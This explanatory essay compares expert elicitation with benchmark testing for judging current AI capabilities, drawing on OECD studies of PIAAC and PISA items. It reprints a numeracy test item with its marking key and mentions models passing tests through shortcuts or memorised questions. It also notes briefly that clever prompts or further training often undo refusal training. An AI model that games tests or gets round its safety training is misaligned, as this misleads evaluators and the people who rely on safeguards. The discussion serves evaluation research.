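# What AI can do now: expert judgement and benchmark results compared

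## Two ways to find out what AI can do now

Governments, companies and researchers commonly find out what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do now by asking specialists for their judgement or by giving the systems tests and marking the answers. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body that runs large international tests of students and adults, has tried both methods over the past decade. It began with questions written for people, which makes the two methods fairly easy to compare.

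One such question comes from the OECD's Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC), which tests literacy, numeracy and problem solving in people aged 16 to 65. The numeracy question, which appears in Finnish in the University of Jyväskylä's *Esimerkkitehtävä 3* ("Sample task 3"), concerns a nuclear reactor at Barsebäck that the Swedish government closed in 2005. The reactor produced an average of 3,572 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity a year, and a large offshore wind turbine produces about 6,000 megawatt-hours (MWh). Test-takers must work out how many turbines would replace the reactor, using a small table that shows that one GWh is 1,000 MWh. The reactor's output was therefore 3,572,000 MWh, and dividing by 6,000 gives 595.3. The marking key in *Centrales eólicas*, from Spain's Ministry of Education, accepts only 596, 600 and 565, the last evidently a misprint for 595.

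A pocket calculator can do the division in this question, but an AI working from the page must also read the text, notice that the two figures are in different units, and work out that it needs to divide. People find these steps hard too. Tout et al., in *Improving the Quality of Numeracy Skills*, conclude from the survey's data that such tasks are hard largely because people must find the mathematics in a real situation, and less because of the mathematics itself.

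In 2026, anyone with a chatbot can test it on the turbine question in a minute. When the OECD first put the survey's questions to computer scientists in 2016, there was no general-purpose chatbot to test, so the practical option was to ask people who knew the field.

### Asking specialists

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for collecting and combining the judgements of specialists. Baret, Révai and colleagues, in their account of the OECD project's methods, explain that it grew out of the need to supplement sparse or missing evidence when a decision cannot wait. For the turbine question, it means asking a group of computer scientists whether current technology could answer it. Each replies yes, no or maybe, or gives a probability, preferably with reasons. Someone then has to combine the dozen replies into a single answer.

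The organisers can do this by averaging the replies, either counting everyone equally or giving more weight to those who did well on trial questions with known answers. Averaging works with many experts and long lists of questions. But equal weights ignore differences in expertise, so a language specialist's judgement about a diagram counts as much as a computer vision specialist's. Unequal weights are hard to get right and may annoy the experts.

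Alternatively, the experts can talk until they agree. Someone who knows of a relevant system can then tell the others about it, which is important because nobody follows the whole field. But the group may defer to its most forceful members or become more confident than the evidence warrants.

Many procedures mix arithmetic and discussion. In the Delphi method, experts answer a survey anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers, and answer again, for as many rounds as they are willing to do. Anonymity should reduce the pressure to conform, while the summaries share information among the experts.

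Whatever the procedure, the result is a report of what experts believe. If most of a panel replies yes to the turbine question, that means most of them think a system could answer it, even if none of them has seen one do so.

### Running the system

The other method is to give the system the question and check its answer against the key. Each question or task is called an item, and a benchmark is a fixed set of items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. OECD's *Setting the stage* mentions ImageNet, a collection of pictures that systems must classify, and GLUE, a set of language tasks such as telling whether a sentence expresses positive or negative sentiment. The numeracy test in the Survey of Adult Skills, which has 56 items according to OECD's *What the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC) measures*, was not written as a benchmark but would become one if researchers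 ran AI systems on it and scored their answers.

The score is usually the share of items that the system gets right, and the scoring rule determines what counts as right. For an item about reading a thermometer, the Institute for Adult Learning's *Numeracy Sample Items* gives any value between −4 and −5 as correct. The Spanish key for the turbine question allows no such range, so a system that replied "595.3" would get no mark even though its arithmetic was correct.

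The OECD has run systems on PISA, its test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science. Schleicher, in *ChatGPT and PISA*, reports that ChatGPT answered 28% of a set of the mathematics tasks, and that a later model in the same GPT family answered 46% in March 2023. In science the figures were 65% and 85%. (Schleicher dates the earlier results to March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, so either the date or the name of the system must be wrong.)

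Whether 46% is a good score depends on how people do on the same test. A human baseline is the score of a described group of people on that test under described conditions. For the PIAAC numeracy test, OECD's *Implications of evolving AI capabilities for employment and education* puts the average adult's score at 57% of the items. The survey also sorts adults into proficiency levels. OECD's *The relevance of information-processing skills in rapidly changing societies* explains that a person at a given point on the underlying scale has a 67% chance of completing an item of matching difficulty, with a higher chance on easier items and a lower chance on harder ones. Over the whole numeracy test, an adult at Level 2 would complete 52% of the items, one at Level 3 would complete 74%, and one at Level 4 would complete 90%. A system that scored 66% would do better than the average adult but worse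 than an adult at Level 3, so calling it "human-level" would tell a reader very little without saying which people it was compared with.

A person and an AI system can get the same score on a test without having the same abilities. People who write tests for adults take eyesight and common sense for granted. The OECD points out that an item that requires the test-taker to count the objects in a picture measures counting in a person, but may mostly measure object recognition in a machine.

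### Two meanings of "elicitation"

Researchers who test AI systems also use the word "elicitation", but differently. Model elicitation is the effort testers make to get an AI system's best performance, using prompts, tools, extra training or repeated attempts. One tester might paste in the turbine question and accept the first reply. Another might have the system write out its steps, give it a calculator, run it twenty times and keep the most common answer. Both could accurately report different scores for the same system. Expert elicitation is always done with people and model elicitation with AI systems. Without the qualifier, a complaint about "weak elicitation" could refer to a badly run panel or a badly prompted model.

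The two meet in practice. In the 2016 study, the OECD asked its experts to imagine a team with one year and USD 1 million to build and refine a system for the test using current techniques, so the experts were partly judging how much such a team could achieve. A usable definition of current capability therefore has to include conditions. It is what existing AI systems, or systems built from existing techniques, can do at a stated date under stated conditions. An answer to the turbine question is hard to check and may easily be misread if it leaves out the date and the permitted effort.

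### Estimating the present is not forecasting

Baret and colleagues write that rating AI on human tests is "not primarily a forecasting task", although people often use expert elicitation to look ahead. The raters estimate what AI can do now. Somebody with the right system, the test and enough time could check that estimate today, whereas nobody can check a forecast before its date arrives.

The OECD's figures include both an estimate of current ability and a forecast. In 2021 and 2022 its experts estimated that the AI of the day could answer between 66% and 73% of the numeracy items, depending on how their votes were counted, and they expected AI to answer all of them by 2026. In principle, a determined team could have tested the estimate that same year. The forecast also depended on how fast research would move and where companies would invest, which no test in 2022 could have settled.

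Two forecasters may give different dates and both be reasonable, but if two computer scientists disagree about whether present systems can answer the turbine question, one of them is mistaken or they have different questions in mind. Baret and colleagues thought consensus highly desirable partly because current capabilities "should be knowable".

Judging what AI can do now overlaps somewhat with forecasting. Someone who imagines a year of development is making a small forecast about how the project would turn out. The OECD dealt with this in its later ratings on the PISA science test by letting experts assume any application of existing techniques, but no research to invent new ones. Forecasts also draw on knowledge of the present. The experts in the 2016 study were more confident in their five-year projections than in longer ones, because they could tie the shorter ones to research projects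 already under way.

### Why nobody can simply look it up

Estimates of what AI can do now are needed partly because the existing facts are spread over thousands of separate results, most of them in technical language. A specialist in language processing may not know what the best vision systems can do, and a test question with a chart requires both language processing and vision. The results are even harder for outsiders to interpret. OECD's *From PISA to AI* gives the example of an OpenAI model, o1, that scored 0.893 on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions in academic subjects. An education minister could not tell from that score which jobs the model could do or which school subjects it has mastered, and the OECD says that "no one really knows" what it means for the wider economy.

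Many abilities have no benchmark results. Researchers build benchmarks mainly in the areas where they are working, and they tend to leave out tasks that are far too easy or far too hard for current systems, since such tasks would not separate one system from another. The OECD's examples of ordinary work without benchmarks include managing a rowdy classroom, placing a tile on a roof and negotiating a contract. Expert judgement may be the only evidence available for such tasks until somebody builds a test.

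Results also go out of date quickly. ChatGPT appeared roughly a year after the OECD's core panel had finished its 2021 ratings. The AI capability ratings that the OECD published in June 2025 covered systems released up to the end of 2024 and left out newer "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering.

The OECD changed its methods in response to these problems. In 2016 it asked experts to rate AI on the Survey of Adult Skills, and in 2021–22 it repeated the exercise, adding PISA questions and occupational tasks. The ratings took more time and money than the team had expected, and the experts still disagreed. They also kept citing benchmark results to justify their ratings, so the project began using those results directly, and experts now mainly find and interpret them. The OECD used this approach to produce its June 2025 ratings.

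### Who needs the answer, and what mistakes cost

Employment ministries want to know which tasks machines could take over, and a small error in estimating AI's capabilities can change the answer considerably. The OECD calculated that AI could affect the literacy-related tasks of 59% of workers. This was the share who use literacy daily at work and whose proficiency is at or below Level 3, the level the experts thought AI had reached. If the experts had placed AI one level lower, the same calculation would have given 32%.

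Estimates of automation risk depend on the method used as well as on what the technology can do. Carl Frey and Michael Osborne started from expert ratings of 70 occupations and estimated that 47% of US employment was at high risk of automation. According to the OECD, two later studies done with its support looked at individual jobs rather than whole occupations and arrived at 9% and 14%. The later studies covered many countries, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a government would presumably plan differently for 47% than for 9%. An estimate that is too high may lead people to retrain when they could have stayed in their occupations, while one that is too low gives workers no warning. Even a correct estimate describes only what is technically possible, and whether employers adopt the technology also depends on costs, regulation and social acceptance.

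Underestimating AI leads schools to keep preparing students for tasks that employers will soon give to software, while overestimating it could lead a ministry to neglect skills that people still need. But an accurate estimate alone is not enough to decide what schools should teach. The OECD argues that literacy and numeracy remain valuable even as machines do very well on tests of them, because people need these skills to learn almost anything else.

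Safety policy depends more directly on capability estimates. The European Union's AI Act requires regular monitoring of what AI can do, and regulators and developers need to know whether a system could, for example, help an attacker break into a computer network. If they overrate a system, they may hold back a useful product and focus scarce attention on the wrong one. If they underrate it, they could release a dangerous system without safeguards, and some of the resulting harm might be impossible to undo. For serious risks, underrating seems the worse mistake, so safety testers have reason to put heavy effort into model elicitation to find the most a system can do. An employment ministry may care more about what the same system does in ordinary use at an ordinary price.

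## When a current capability can be known, and when it cannot

Experts' ratings of current AI capabilities varied considerably in every exploratory study the OECD ran. If these capabilities "should be knowable", as Baret and colleagues put it, experts with the same evidence ought to give the same ratings.

Some of this was because not every panel member knew facts that could be known. But the experts also interpreted the task differently. Some judged whether a system could answer the particular questions in front of them, while others treated the questions as a sample of a much broader ability. In 2021, their ratings on the numeracy test diverged, even though their written reasons and the discussion afterwards showed that they largely agreed about what AI could do. When people agree on the facts but give different ratings, the question is probably underspecified.

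### The five parts of a capability claim

A claim that AI "can do adult numeracy" can be tested only once someone specifies which system it is about, which tasks it covers, what conditions and effort it allows, what counts as success, and how reliably the system must succeed. For example, the claim could be that a named chatbot, in the version on sale on 1 December 2026, answers at least 42 of the 56 numeracy items correctly in nine runs out of ten when given images of the items and a calculator. A score of 42 is roughly that of an adult at Level 3. Two people who ran this test properly would get the same answer, apart from some chance variation, so the result would show which of them was right if they had disagreed beforehand.

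If any of the five parts is left out, two informed people can disagree without either being wrong. One part is the system, which could mean a model or the product built around it. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin (2024) point out that a language model is a mathematical function that takes in fragments of text and scores every possible next fragment. Producing an answer requires another procedure to choose among the fragments, and a commercial product may add hidden instructions, tools, and filters that block some questions and answers. Harding and Sharadin count only the function as the model and treat everything else as conditions of the test, though they admit that this is largely a matter of convention. If a product had a perfect filter, one person could truthfully say that the product cannot write hate speech and another that the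 model inside it can.

The tasks in a test must also be similar enough to the tasks we want to know about. Harding and Sharadin imagine Kevin, who may or may not be able to tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. His results on Yuan dynasty vases would be evidence of his skill with Ming vases only if the two kinds are similar enough. Wording matters too, because rephrasing a question or changing its layout can change an AI system's answer. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, note that a benchmark usually includes only one phrasing of each question, so a system might answer the turbine question as printed but fail when it is reworded.

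For an AI system, the conditions and effort allowed mostly concern model elicitation. For Kevin, the equivalents are the lighting in the room and whether he may pick up the vases.

Whether a model counts as succeeding can depend on the scoring rule or on how high the standard is. GPT-4 once appeared to get worse at a coding task between two updates because, according to Harding and Sharadin, the scoring rule could not handle a superficial change in how the model laid out its code. The standard may also be higher than people realise. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes a bias called "anthropofabulation", in which critics compare machines with an inflated idea of what humans can do.

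A single percentage can hide how reliable a model is. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) gives an example with ten tasks and four attempts at each. One imaginary model solves six of the tasks on every attempt and never solves the other four. Another solves nine tasks on some attempts, but none on all four. They could both have an overall pass rate of 60%. Whether the second model can do nine of the tasks or none depends on whether it has to solve a task once or on every attempt for the task to count.

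*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for a model's probability of success at a task. A task counts as practically impossible for the model on a given computing budget if the probability is below the first threshold, which is close to zero. The model counts as able to solve the task reliably if the probability is above the second, higher threshold. How high the second threshold should be presumably depends on the purpose. A bank would want its software to add correctly nearly every time, whereas someone worried about hate speech may care if a model produces it even once.

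### Which claims can be checked

The OECD's premise works best for a released system on a specified task. Anyone with access can run the test, so lasting disagreement would be a little surprising. But developers update their products and do not always disclose hidden instructions and filters, so testers may not know exactly what they have tested.

A claim about a system that nobody has built is much harder to check. When the OECD asked experts to imagine what a team could build in one year with USD 1 million, there would be no system to observe until somebody spent the money. If a team built one and it passed, that would settle the matter, but if it failed, a better team might still have succeeded. The OECD's later ratings of occupational tasks set no limit on development effort, which makes a "no" harder still to confirm. Experts who disagree about such a system disagree partly about how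 an engineering project would go, and each may have good grounds.

An unreleased system has definite capabilities, but only the developer's staff can observe them. Baret and colleagues found that computer scientists in industry were often uncomfortable about taking part in the ratings because of business secrecy. A panel of academics could therefore know everything published, agree unanimously, and still be wrong about the best system in existence. They could avoid this error by limiting their claim to released systems or by being given access to unreleased ones, but not by further discussion among themselves.

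People can see the same answers from the same system and still disagree about whether it has a broadly defined capability such as "understanding". One person may say a system understands numbers if it can solve unfamiliar problems, while another requires something like a conscious grasp of quantity. Chen and Lombrozo write that claims about machine understanding need an account of what understanding is and how to evaluate it, and that AI researchers have not agreed on one. More tests are unlikely to resolve the disagreement until the two people agree on which tasks would count as evidence.

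This problem is milder for narrower words. The usual benchmark score gives every item equal weight as evidence of the ability. Item response theory, which underlies many modern exams for people, estimates the ability from the pattern of answers. In a common form, the probability of a correct answer to item *i* is σ(*a*ᵢθ − *b*ᵢ). θ is the test-taker's ability, *b*ᵢ is the item's difficulty, *a*ᵢ is how sharply the item separates strong from weak test-takers, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. Two systems that each get 40 of the 56 numeracy items right can therefore receive different ability estimates if they miss different items.

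Jo and Wilson think evaluators should say which method they are using, but do not think either is the correct one. They also warn that both methods treat mistakes as random noise. Much of an AI system's error depends systematically on things like wording, so repeating the same wording many times will not average it out.

Claims that an ability is absent are the hardest to establish. The claim "No current system can answer the turbine question" covers every system, prompt and tool that someone might reasonably try, and a tester can try only some of them.

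### Why a failure shows less than a success

One verified success shows that a system can sometimes do a task under those conditions, which refutes the claim that it completely lacks the ability. It does not show that the system can do the task reliably. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) therefore distinguishes between claims that a capability is completely absent, partially present and robustly present.

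To count a result as verified, the tester has to rule out luck as well as check the answer. Harding and Sharadin describe a program that ignores its input and picks every fragment of text at random. It could produce a correct sum by chance, but nobody would say that it can do arithmetic. The role of luck depends on the task: a random guess at a four-option multiple-choice question is right a quarter of the time, while a long computer program almost never works by accident. The tester also has to check that the system did not already have the answer from its training data or the prompt.

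Failures can still put a limit on how often a system succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest success rate reasonably compatible with such a run, we set this equal to 0.05 and solve for *p*, which gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the answer is close to 3/*n*. No success in 100 attempts therefore means, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is below about 3% (the exact figure is 2.95%). The approximation is less accurate for 20 attempts, where it gives 15% and the exact figure is 13.9%.

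This "rule of three" is familiar in medicine. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it, for samples of more than 30 patients, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication might otherwise conclude that it never happens.

For AI, an upper limit of 3% on the success rate is often not very reassuring. A system with a true success rate of 1% would fail 100 times in a row more than a third of the time. Yet someone who could make 1,000 attempts and recognise a correct answer would almost certainly get one from that system. A tester would need about 3,000 attempts without a success to bring the limit down to 0.1%.

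The calculation also applies only to the way the tester elicited the capability. A hundred failures with one prompt limit how high the success rate with that prompt is likely to be, but they are little evidence of how the system would perform with a better prompt, a calculator or more computing time. Repeated runs are also not always independent. If the tester has set the system to always choose the highest-scoring next fragment of text, 100 runs will normally produce the same answer 100 times and should count as one attempt.

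*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects to using such limits as estimates. It recommends combining the run of failures with whatever else is known, because a cautious upper limit can do harm when someone bases a later decision on it. This seems right for AI too. If a system solves every similar problem and then fails the turbine question 30 times, the most likely explanation may be a fault in the test, such as an image that did not load. If no system has come close to doing a task, 30 failures still leave a formal limit of 10%, which is far higher than anyone should believe. The rule is still useful for countering claims that a short run of failures means a system will never succeed.

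One success shows that a system can sometimes do a task, but showing that it almost always succeeds takes many attempts. A system that succeeds 100 times out of 100 has, with 95% confidence, a success rate above about 97%. Showing that a system almost always fails takes just as many attempts.

### Competence and performance

Psychologists have long had to interpret failures by infants and animals that cannot explain what went wrong. They distinguish competence, the underlying knowledge or capacity, from performance, which is what the subject does on a particular occasion. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction in the 1960s, and *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) argues for applying it to machines.

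Babies seem to expect objects to fall. When psychologists show them puppet shows in which an object floats without support, they stare for longer, as if surprised. They still drop their toys, because they have poor control of their hands. Firestone gives a comparable case for image classifiers. Some confidently give a pattern of stripes and swirls the seemingly absurd label "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick from a fixed list. People who had to choose from labels on the same list agreed with the machine more often than chance would predict.

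*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) extends the argument to language models. It defines competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions, without reference to knowledge. In one of its examples, researchers found that people did better than language models on sentences with clauses nested inside one another, but only the people had received instructions, training and feedback. When another researcher put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. In another case, a model filled a gap in a sentence wrongly when it had only a few steps of internal computation, and correctly when it had more.

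Researchers can also look at the probabilities a model assigns to possible answers, not just the answer it writes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of whether a model can track somebody's false belief. A model without chat training may be unable to reply in the required format but still assign a higher probability to the correct completion than to the wrong one.

This could protect every claim of ability from refutation, because an enthusiast can blame any failure on the prompt, the format or the computing budget. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) suggests that a person or system that cannot do something may still know how to do it, but only if removing some impediment would be enough to restore the ability. Someone therefore has to remove the supposed obstacle and test the system again. If it still fails, the failure begins to count against the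 claimed competence.

Firestone accepts that a failure sometimes reflects a real lack of capacity. Chimpanzees cannot pronounce English, so researchers raised one among people and taught it sign language. It learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it more likely that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language. Similarly, nine image-recognition networks learned to tell whether two shapes were touching but did little better than chance at telling whether they were the same. Neither poor eyesight nor a restricted list of answers could explain the failure, and Firestone treats it as a real difference from human vision.

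The method is harder to apply when people disagree about what counts as an obstacle. Taylor Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person on puzzles such as completing a pattern of letters. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then shuffled the alphabet and found that the models did worse. They took this as evidence against a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb's group replied that the shuffled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool for running code. Millière and Rathkopf are sympathetic to the reply but note that people solving the puzzle also have to keep track of positions.

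Whether counting is an obstacle or part of the task depends on how one defines analogical reasoning, and no experiment will decide that. It is easier to test separately whether an AI system can solve shuffled puzzles with a code tool and whether it can solve them without one. The answers may differ.

Some researchers would rather settle disputes about what a model can do by looking inside it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* sets out one definition under which a model has a capability for addition if any part of its network can perform addition, regardless of when that part is active. Millière and Rathkopf describe small networks that had already formed a general method for a kind of addition while memorised answers were still interfering with their results. Those networks had the capability under this definition, although someone judging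 by their test scores would have concluded that they lacked it. The test scores seem more relevant to someone deciding whether to use such a network, but the hidden method may matter more to someone worried about what further training could bring out.

### What it means for a model to have a capability

According to Harding and Sharadin, most AI researchers use a simple definition, in which a model can do a task if it does so reliably under some conditions. This handles failures well, because failing with a bad prompt doesn't show that the model can't do the task. But the definition is too lenient about successes. Someone asked to separate genuine vases from forgeries might sort every vase in a test correctly because they have memorised them, or because the forgeries happen to be in worse condition.

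Language models can use shortcuts on a test or memorise its questions. BERT, an early model, scored highly on tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts, such as checking whether the two sentences shared words. Its scores fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers. GPT-4 had memorised most of a well-known set of questions about cause and effect.

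Harding and Sharadin therefore add a requirement. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever its output is best explained as directed at that task. They call directing output at a task "trying", without implying that the model has intentions.

An evaluator can test whether a model is attempting a task by changing the input. If a model answers "57" to "What is 23 + 34?", its answer should change when 23 becomes 24, and should stay the same when "plus" replaces the plus sign. A model instructed to always output 57 fails this check because it still answers "57" when the sum is 58. The evaluator runs many questions under several sets of conditions, discards the outputs that were not attempts at the task, and checks whether the model reliably succeeded on the rest under at least one set of conditions.

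The account explains refusals well. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, but a cleverly worded prompt or a little further training often undoes this. Harding and Sharadin conclude that the safety training mostly changes how often the model tries, and leaves intact what it can do when it tries. A refusal is therefore poor evidence that the model lacks a dangerous ability.

Suppose safety training worked so well that no prompt could get the model to attempt hate speech. Most people would say the model had lost the ability, although it might still be true that it would succeed if it tried. In an equivalent case from philosophy, someone with a pathological horror of red sweets would take one if he tried, but cannot bring himself to try. Harding and Sharadin reply that they could also require the attempt to be "practically available" to the model. This looks circular, since what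 is available to a model is much the same as what it can do. They suggest measuring availability by the probability that the model produces a suitable output. Evaluators can use this measure, but someone still has to decide how small a probability counts as unavailable.

They concede other limits. In translation, almost any change to the input changes the task, so there may be no irrelevant change to try. It can also be unclear how much a tester must reword a question before a memorised answer stops helping. And no behavioural test can distinguish two abilities that would produce the same behaviour under all conditions, which might be true of "genuine" understanding and a very good imitation of it. They think evaluators may need to examine the model's internal workings in such cases.

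Under one definition, a model lacks an ability only if no set of conditions would bring it out, but an evaluator can try only a handful. A finding that a model lacks an ability is therefore provisional until someone has searched harder, although a finding that it has one can be fairly secure.

Harding and Sharadin allow that a model may have an ability in one setting that it lacks in general, and for many practical purposes it is enough to know that the model has the ability in that setting. An auctioneer who handles only vases that Kevin has memorised can safely employ him to spot forgeries, but would need to test him again before sending him to an unfamiliar collection.

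## Computer scientists rating AI on tests made for people

Between 2016 and 2022 the OECD asked several groups of computer scientists whether AI could answer questions from its tests for adults and for 15-year-olds. Their ratings of AI's literacy rose over that time, as expected, but their ratings of its numeracy fell, which the OECD called implausible. The fall was due partly to the experts and partly to how the OECD collected and combined their answers.

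### Ways of combining judgements

In the simplest procedure, a one-shot survey, experts fill in a questionnaire alone and the organisers average the answers. Nobody can dominate the group, but an expert who has missed an important new system will not hear about it from the others, and the organisers may never notice if someone misreads the instructions.

In the Delphi method, experts see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again, which gives them a chance to correct such mistakes. This works only if they are willing to answer twice. An expert who moves towards the group's average may have learned something or may just dislike being the odd one out, and the organisers cannot tell which from the numbers.

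In facilitated consensus, such as the Sheffield method, a small group meets, usually face to face, and talks until it agrees. Baret and colleagues consider this suitable for complex questions and for experts from different fields, who may need help understanding one another. The method depends heavily on the facilitator, who has to involve everyone, keep their own views out of the discussion and avoid ending it too early. It is also slow when there are a hundred questions to discuss.

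In the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"), experts make private estimates, discuss them and then estimate again, and the organisers combine the second set mathematically (*Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*, 2021). *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* lists among its advantages that organisers can do much of this remotely. Researchers used the protocol to score emerging issues in *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*. The scores stayed anonymous in both rounds, and participants talked to share information and settle what the terms meant, without being pressed to agree.

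The organisers still have to choose how to combine the second estimates. IDEA participants often give a lower value, an upper value and a best estimate. According to *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)*, the protocol recommends averaging each of these across the group, though the evidence is mixed on whether this works as well as pooling the experts' full probability distributions. If one expert thinks AI could answer between 0% and 20% of a test and another thinks between 80% and 100%, averaging the ends of their ranges gives 40% to 60%, which both of them believe is wrong. Pooling their distributions would show a reader two separate peaks.

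### Weighting experts by their accuracy

None of these procedures requires anyone to check how good the experts' judgements are. Roger Cooke's classical method adds a check by asking the experts calibration questions (also called seed questions) from the same field as the questions of interest. The experts do not know the answers, but the organisers do, or will learn them before the study ends (an option given in *Quantifying uncertainty about future antimicrobial resistance*). *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) describes questions about future events as preferable, presumably because experts cannot look up or remember the answers.

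Suppose that each expert gives three values for every calibration question: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and one that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. Over 20 questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true value below the low value, nine between the low value and the median, nine between the median and the high value, and one above the high value. An expert whose counts are four, six, six and four is overconfident. To measure how badly, the organisers calculate 2*q* Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ/*p*ᵢ), where *q* is the number of questions, *s*ᵢ is the share of true values in each of the four intervals and *p*ᵢ is the share that should be there. This expert's result is 12.4. A well-calibrated expert would get a result at least that large only about 0.6% of the time (using a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom), so this expert's statistical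 accuracy score is 0.006.

The organisers multiply this accuracy score by another for how informative the expert's ranges are, since very wide ranges are likely to contain the right answer but tell us little. They also set a minimum accuracy score and give no weight to experts below it, as *A commentary on “how to interpret expert judgment assessments of twenty-first century* explains.

Experts tend to do badly on these checks. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, found that fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications of the method were statistically accurate. An article in the magazine Resources reports that, of 530 experts up to 2018, about 75% would fail at the usual 5% significance level.

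Weighting seems to help. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, compared several ways of getting a single prediction from the same 530 experts. The baseline averaged the experts' middle values. Combining their full distributions with equal weights, then taking the middle of the result, was 46% better. Doing the same with weights based on performance was 65% better. Most of the gain therefore came from using the experts' stated uncertainty, and a smaller part from the weights.

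Cooke co-wrote both analyses, and others are less convinced. Baret and colleagues cite a 2015 article in which two of them, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe, argue that only experimental evidence can determine whether unequal weighting is useful. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) simulated panels of eight experts with 20 calibration questions. Optimising the weights gave almost all the weight to one or two experts, and the panel then did little or no better on new questions than it did with equal weights. Unequal weights without this optimisation clearly beat equal ones, with error scores 13% to 19% lower.

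Letting experts weight their own judgements is easier but seems worse. *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions* points out that overconfident people would get too much weight and women have tended to rate their own expertise lower than men rate theirs.

The OECD would have had trouble finding calibration questions, because these would have to be test items already tried on an AI system, with results the panel did not know. Keeping up with such results is part of what makes the panel members experts. The OECD gave all its experts equal weight.

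### The first ratings, in 2016

Eleven computer scientists took part in the OECD's pilot study in 2016. Social scientists and other computer scientists had recommended them, according to the OECD's *Methodology for assessing AI capabilities using the Survey of Adult Skills (PIAAC)*, and their specialities included language, reasoning, common sense and computer vision. They received the materials in advance and met for two days. They answered Yes, No or Maybe to whether AI could answer each question from the Survey of Adult Skills, given a hypothetical year of work and a budget of USD 1 million. The OECD concluded that AI performed roughly like an adult at Level 2, and more than half of adults in its member countries score at that level or below.

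The rating process resembled facilitated consensus, but two days were too short for it. Experts who knew of a relevant technique could do little more than mention a research article before the group moved on.

OECD's *AI and the Future of Skills, Volume 2* (2023) explains that some experts answered "Maybe" when they had no idea, while others used it to mean a hesitant Yes.

The experts gave AI its lowest rating on a question that required working out the number of packaged bottles in a picture. They were sure a computer could do the arithmetic, but rated AI low because the packaging hid many of the bottles from the image-recognition systems of the day.

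### The second ratings, in 2021

Six of the 11 experts returned in December 2021, and five new ones joined them. The OECD now used a modified Delphi method. The experts had a week to study the 113 questions, 57 in literacy and 56 in numeracy, and two weeks to rate them all online. They rated how confident they were that AI could do each task, choosing 0%, 25%, 50% ("Maybe"), 75%, 100% or "Don't know" instead of Yes, No or Maybe, and gave their reasons. Ten days later they met online for four hours, and spent most of the time on the questions they had disagreed on. Each expert had a handout that showed their own ratings beside the group's averages.

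To turn the ratings into a test score, the OECD treated 75% and 100% as Yes, treated 0% and 25% as No, and left out the Maybes. It counted a question as solvable if most of the remaining experts said Yes. It recalculated the 2016 results this way to make the years comparable.

The literacy score rose from 55% of the questions in 2016 to 80% in 2021. The OECD's *Changes in AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy between 2016 and 2021* reports a gain of 22 percentage points on Level 2 questions, to 93%, and of 20 points on Level 3 questions, to 68%. The hardest questions showed the largest gain, with the score climbing from 20% to about 70%. These increases are believable mainly because developers had introduced large pre-trained language models in 2018. The statistical evidence is weaker. The OECD describes the rise in the experts' average ratings as significant, but the p-value was 0.08,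 above the usual threshold of 0.05.

The numeracy score, by contrast, fell by 14 percentage points, to 66%, with the largest decline, 35 points, on the hardest questions. OECD's *Experts’ assessments of AI capabilities in literacy and numeracy* reports that, in the majority view of the experts, AI could answer 67% of the easiest questions, 75% of those at Level 2, 63% at Level 3 and 40% of the hardest. This pattern is strange because people do best on the easiest questions.

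Because the first 11 experts disagreed so much about numeracy, the OECD recruited four specialists in mathematical reasoning to rate that test again in September 2022. The first 11 experts' average ratings had a standard deviation of 35 points in numeracy, compared with 14 to 17 points in the literacy and science studies. The numeracy figures for 2021 combine all 15 experts. The single figure of 66% is close to almost none of their views, since five gave average ratings between 0% and 20% and four gave averages between 80% and 100%. (The OECD's chapters count these two groups slightly differently.)

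### How the counting rule changes the result

Whether a panel agrees depends a good deal on how its votes are counted. Suppose 11 experts rate an item: three answer 100%, three 75%, two Maybe, one 25% and two 0%. Leaving out the Maybes and counting 75% and 100% as Yes and the rest as No gives six Yes votes out of nine, which just reaches a two-thirds majority.

The OECD also weighted the ratings by the experts' confidence, counting a rating of 75% as three-quarters of a Yes and a rating of 25% as three-quarters of a No. The Yes side then has 3 + 2.25 = 5.25 out of nine, or 58%, which is still a majority but no longer two-thirds. In another version, each Maybe also counts as half a Yes, which gives 6.25 out of 11, or 57%.

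The OECD calculated these fractions by dividing by the number of experts, even though the weights add up to less. Dividing by the sum of the weights would have given one side a majority on nearly every item. Instead, weighting reduced the number of numeracy items with a simple majority from 53 to 42.

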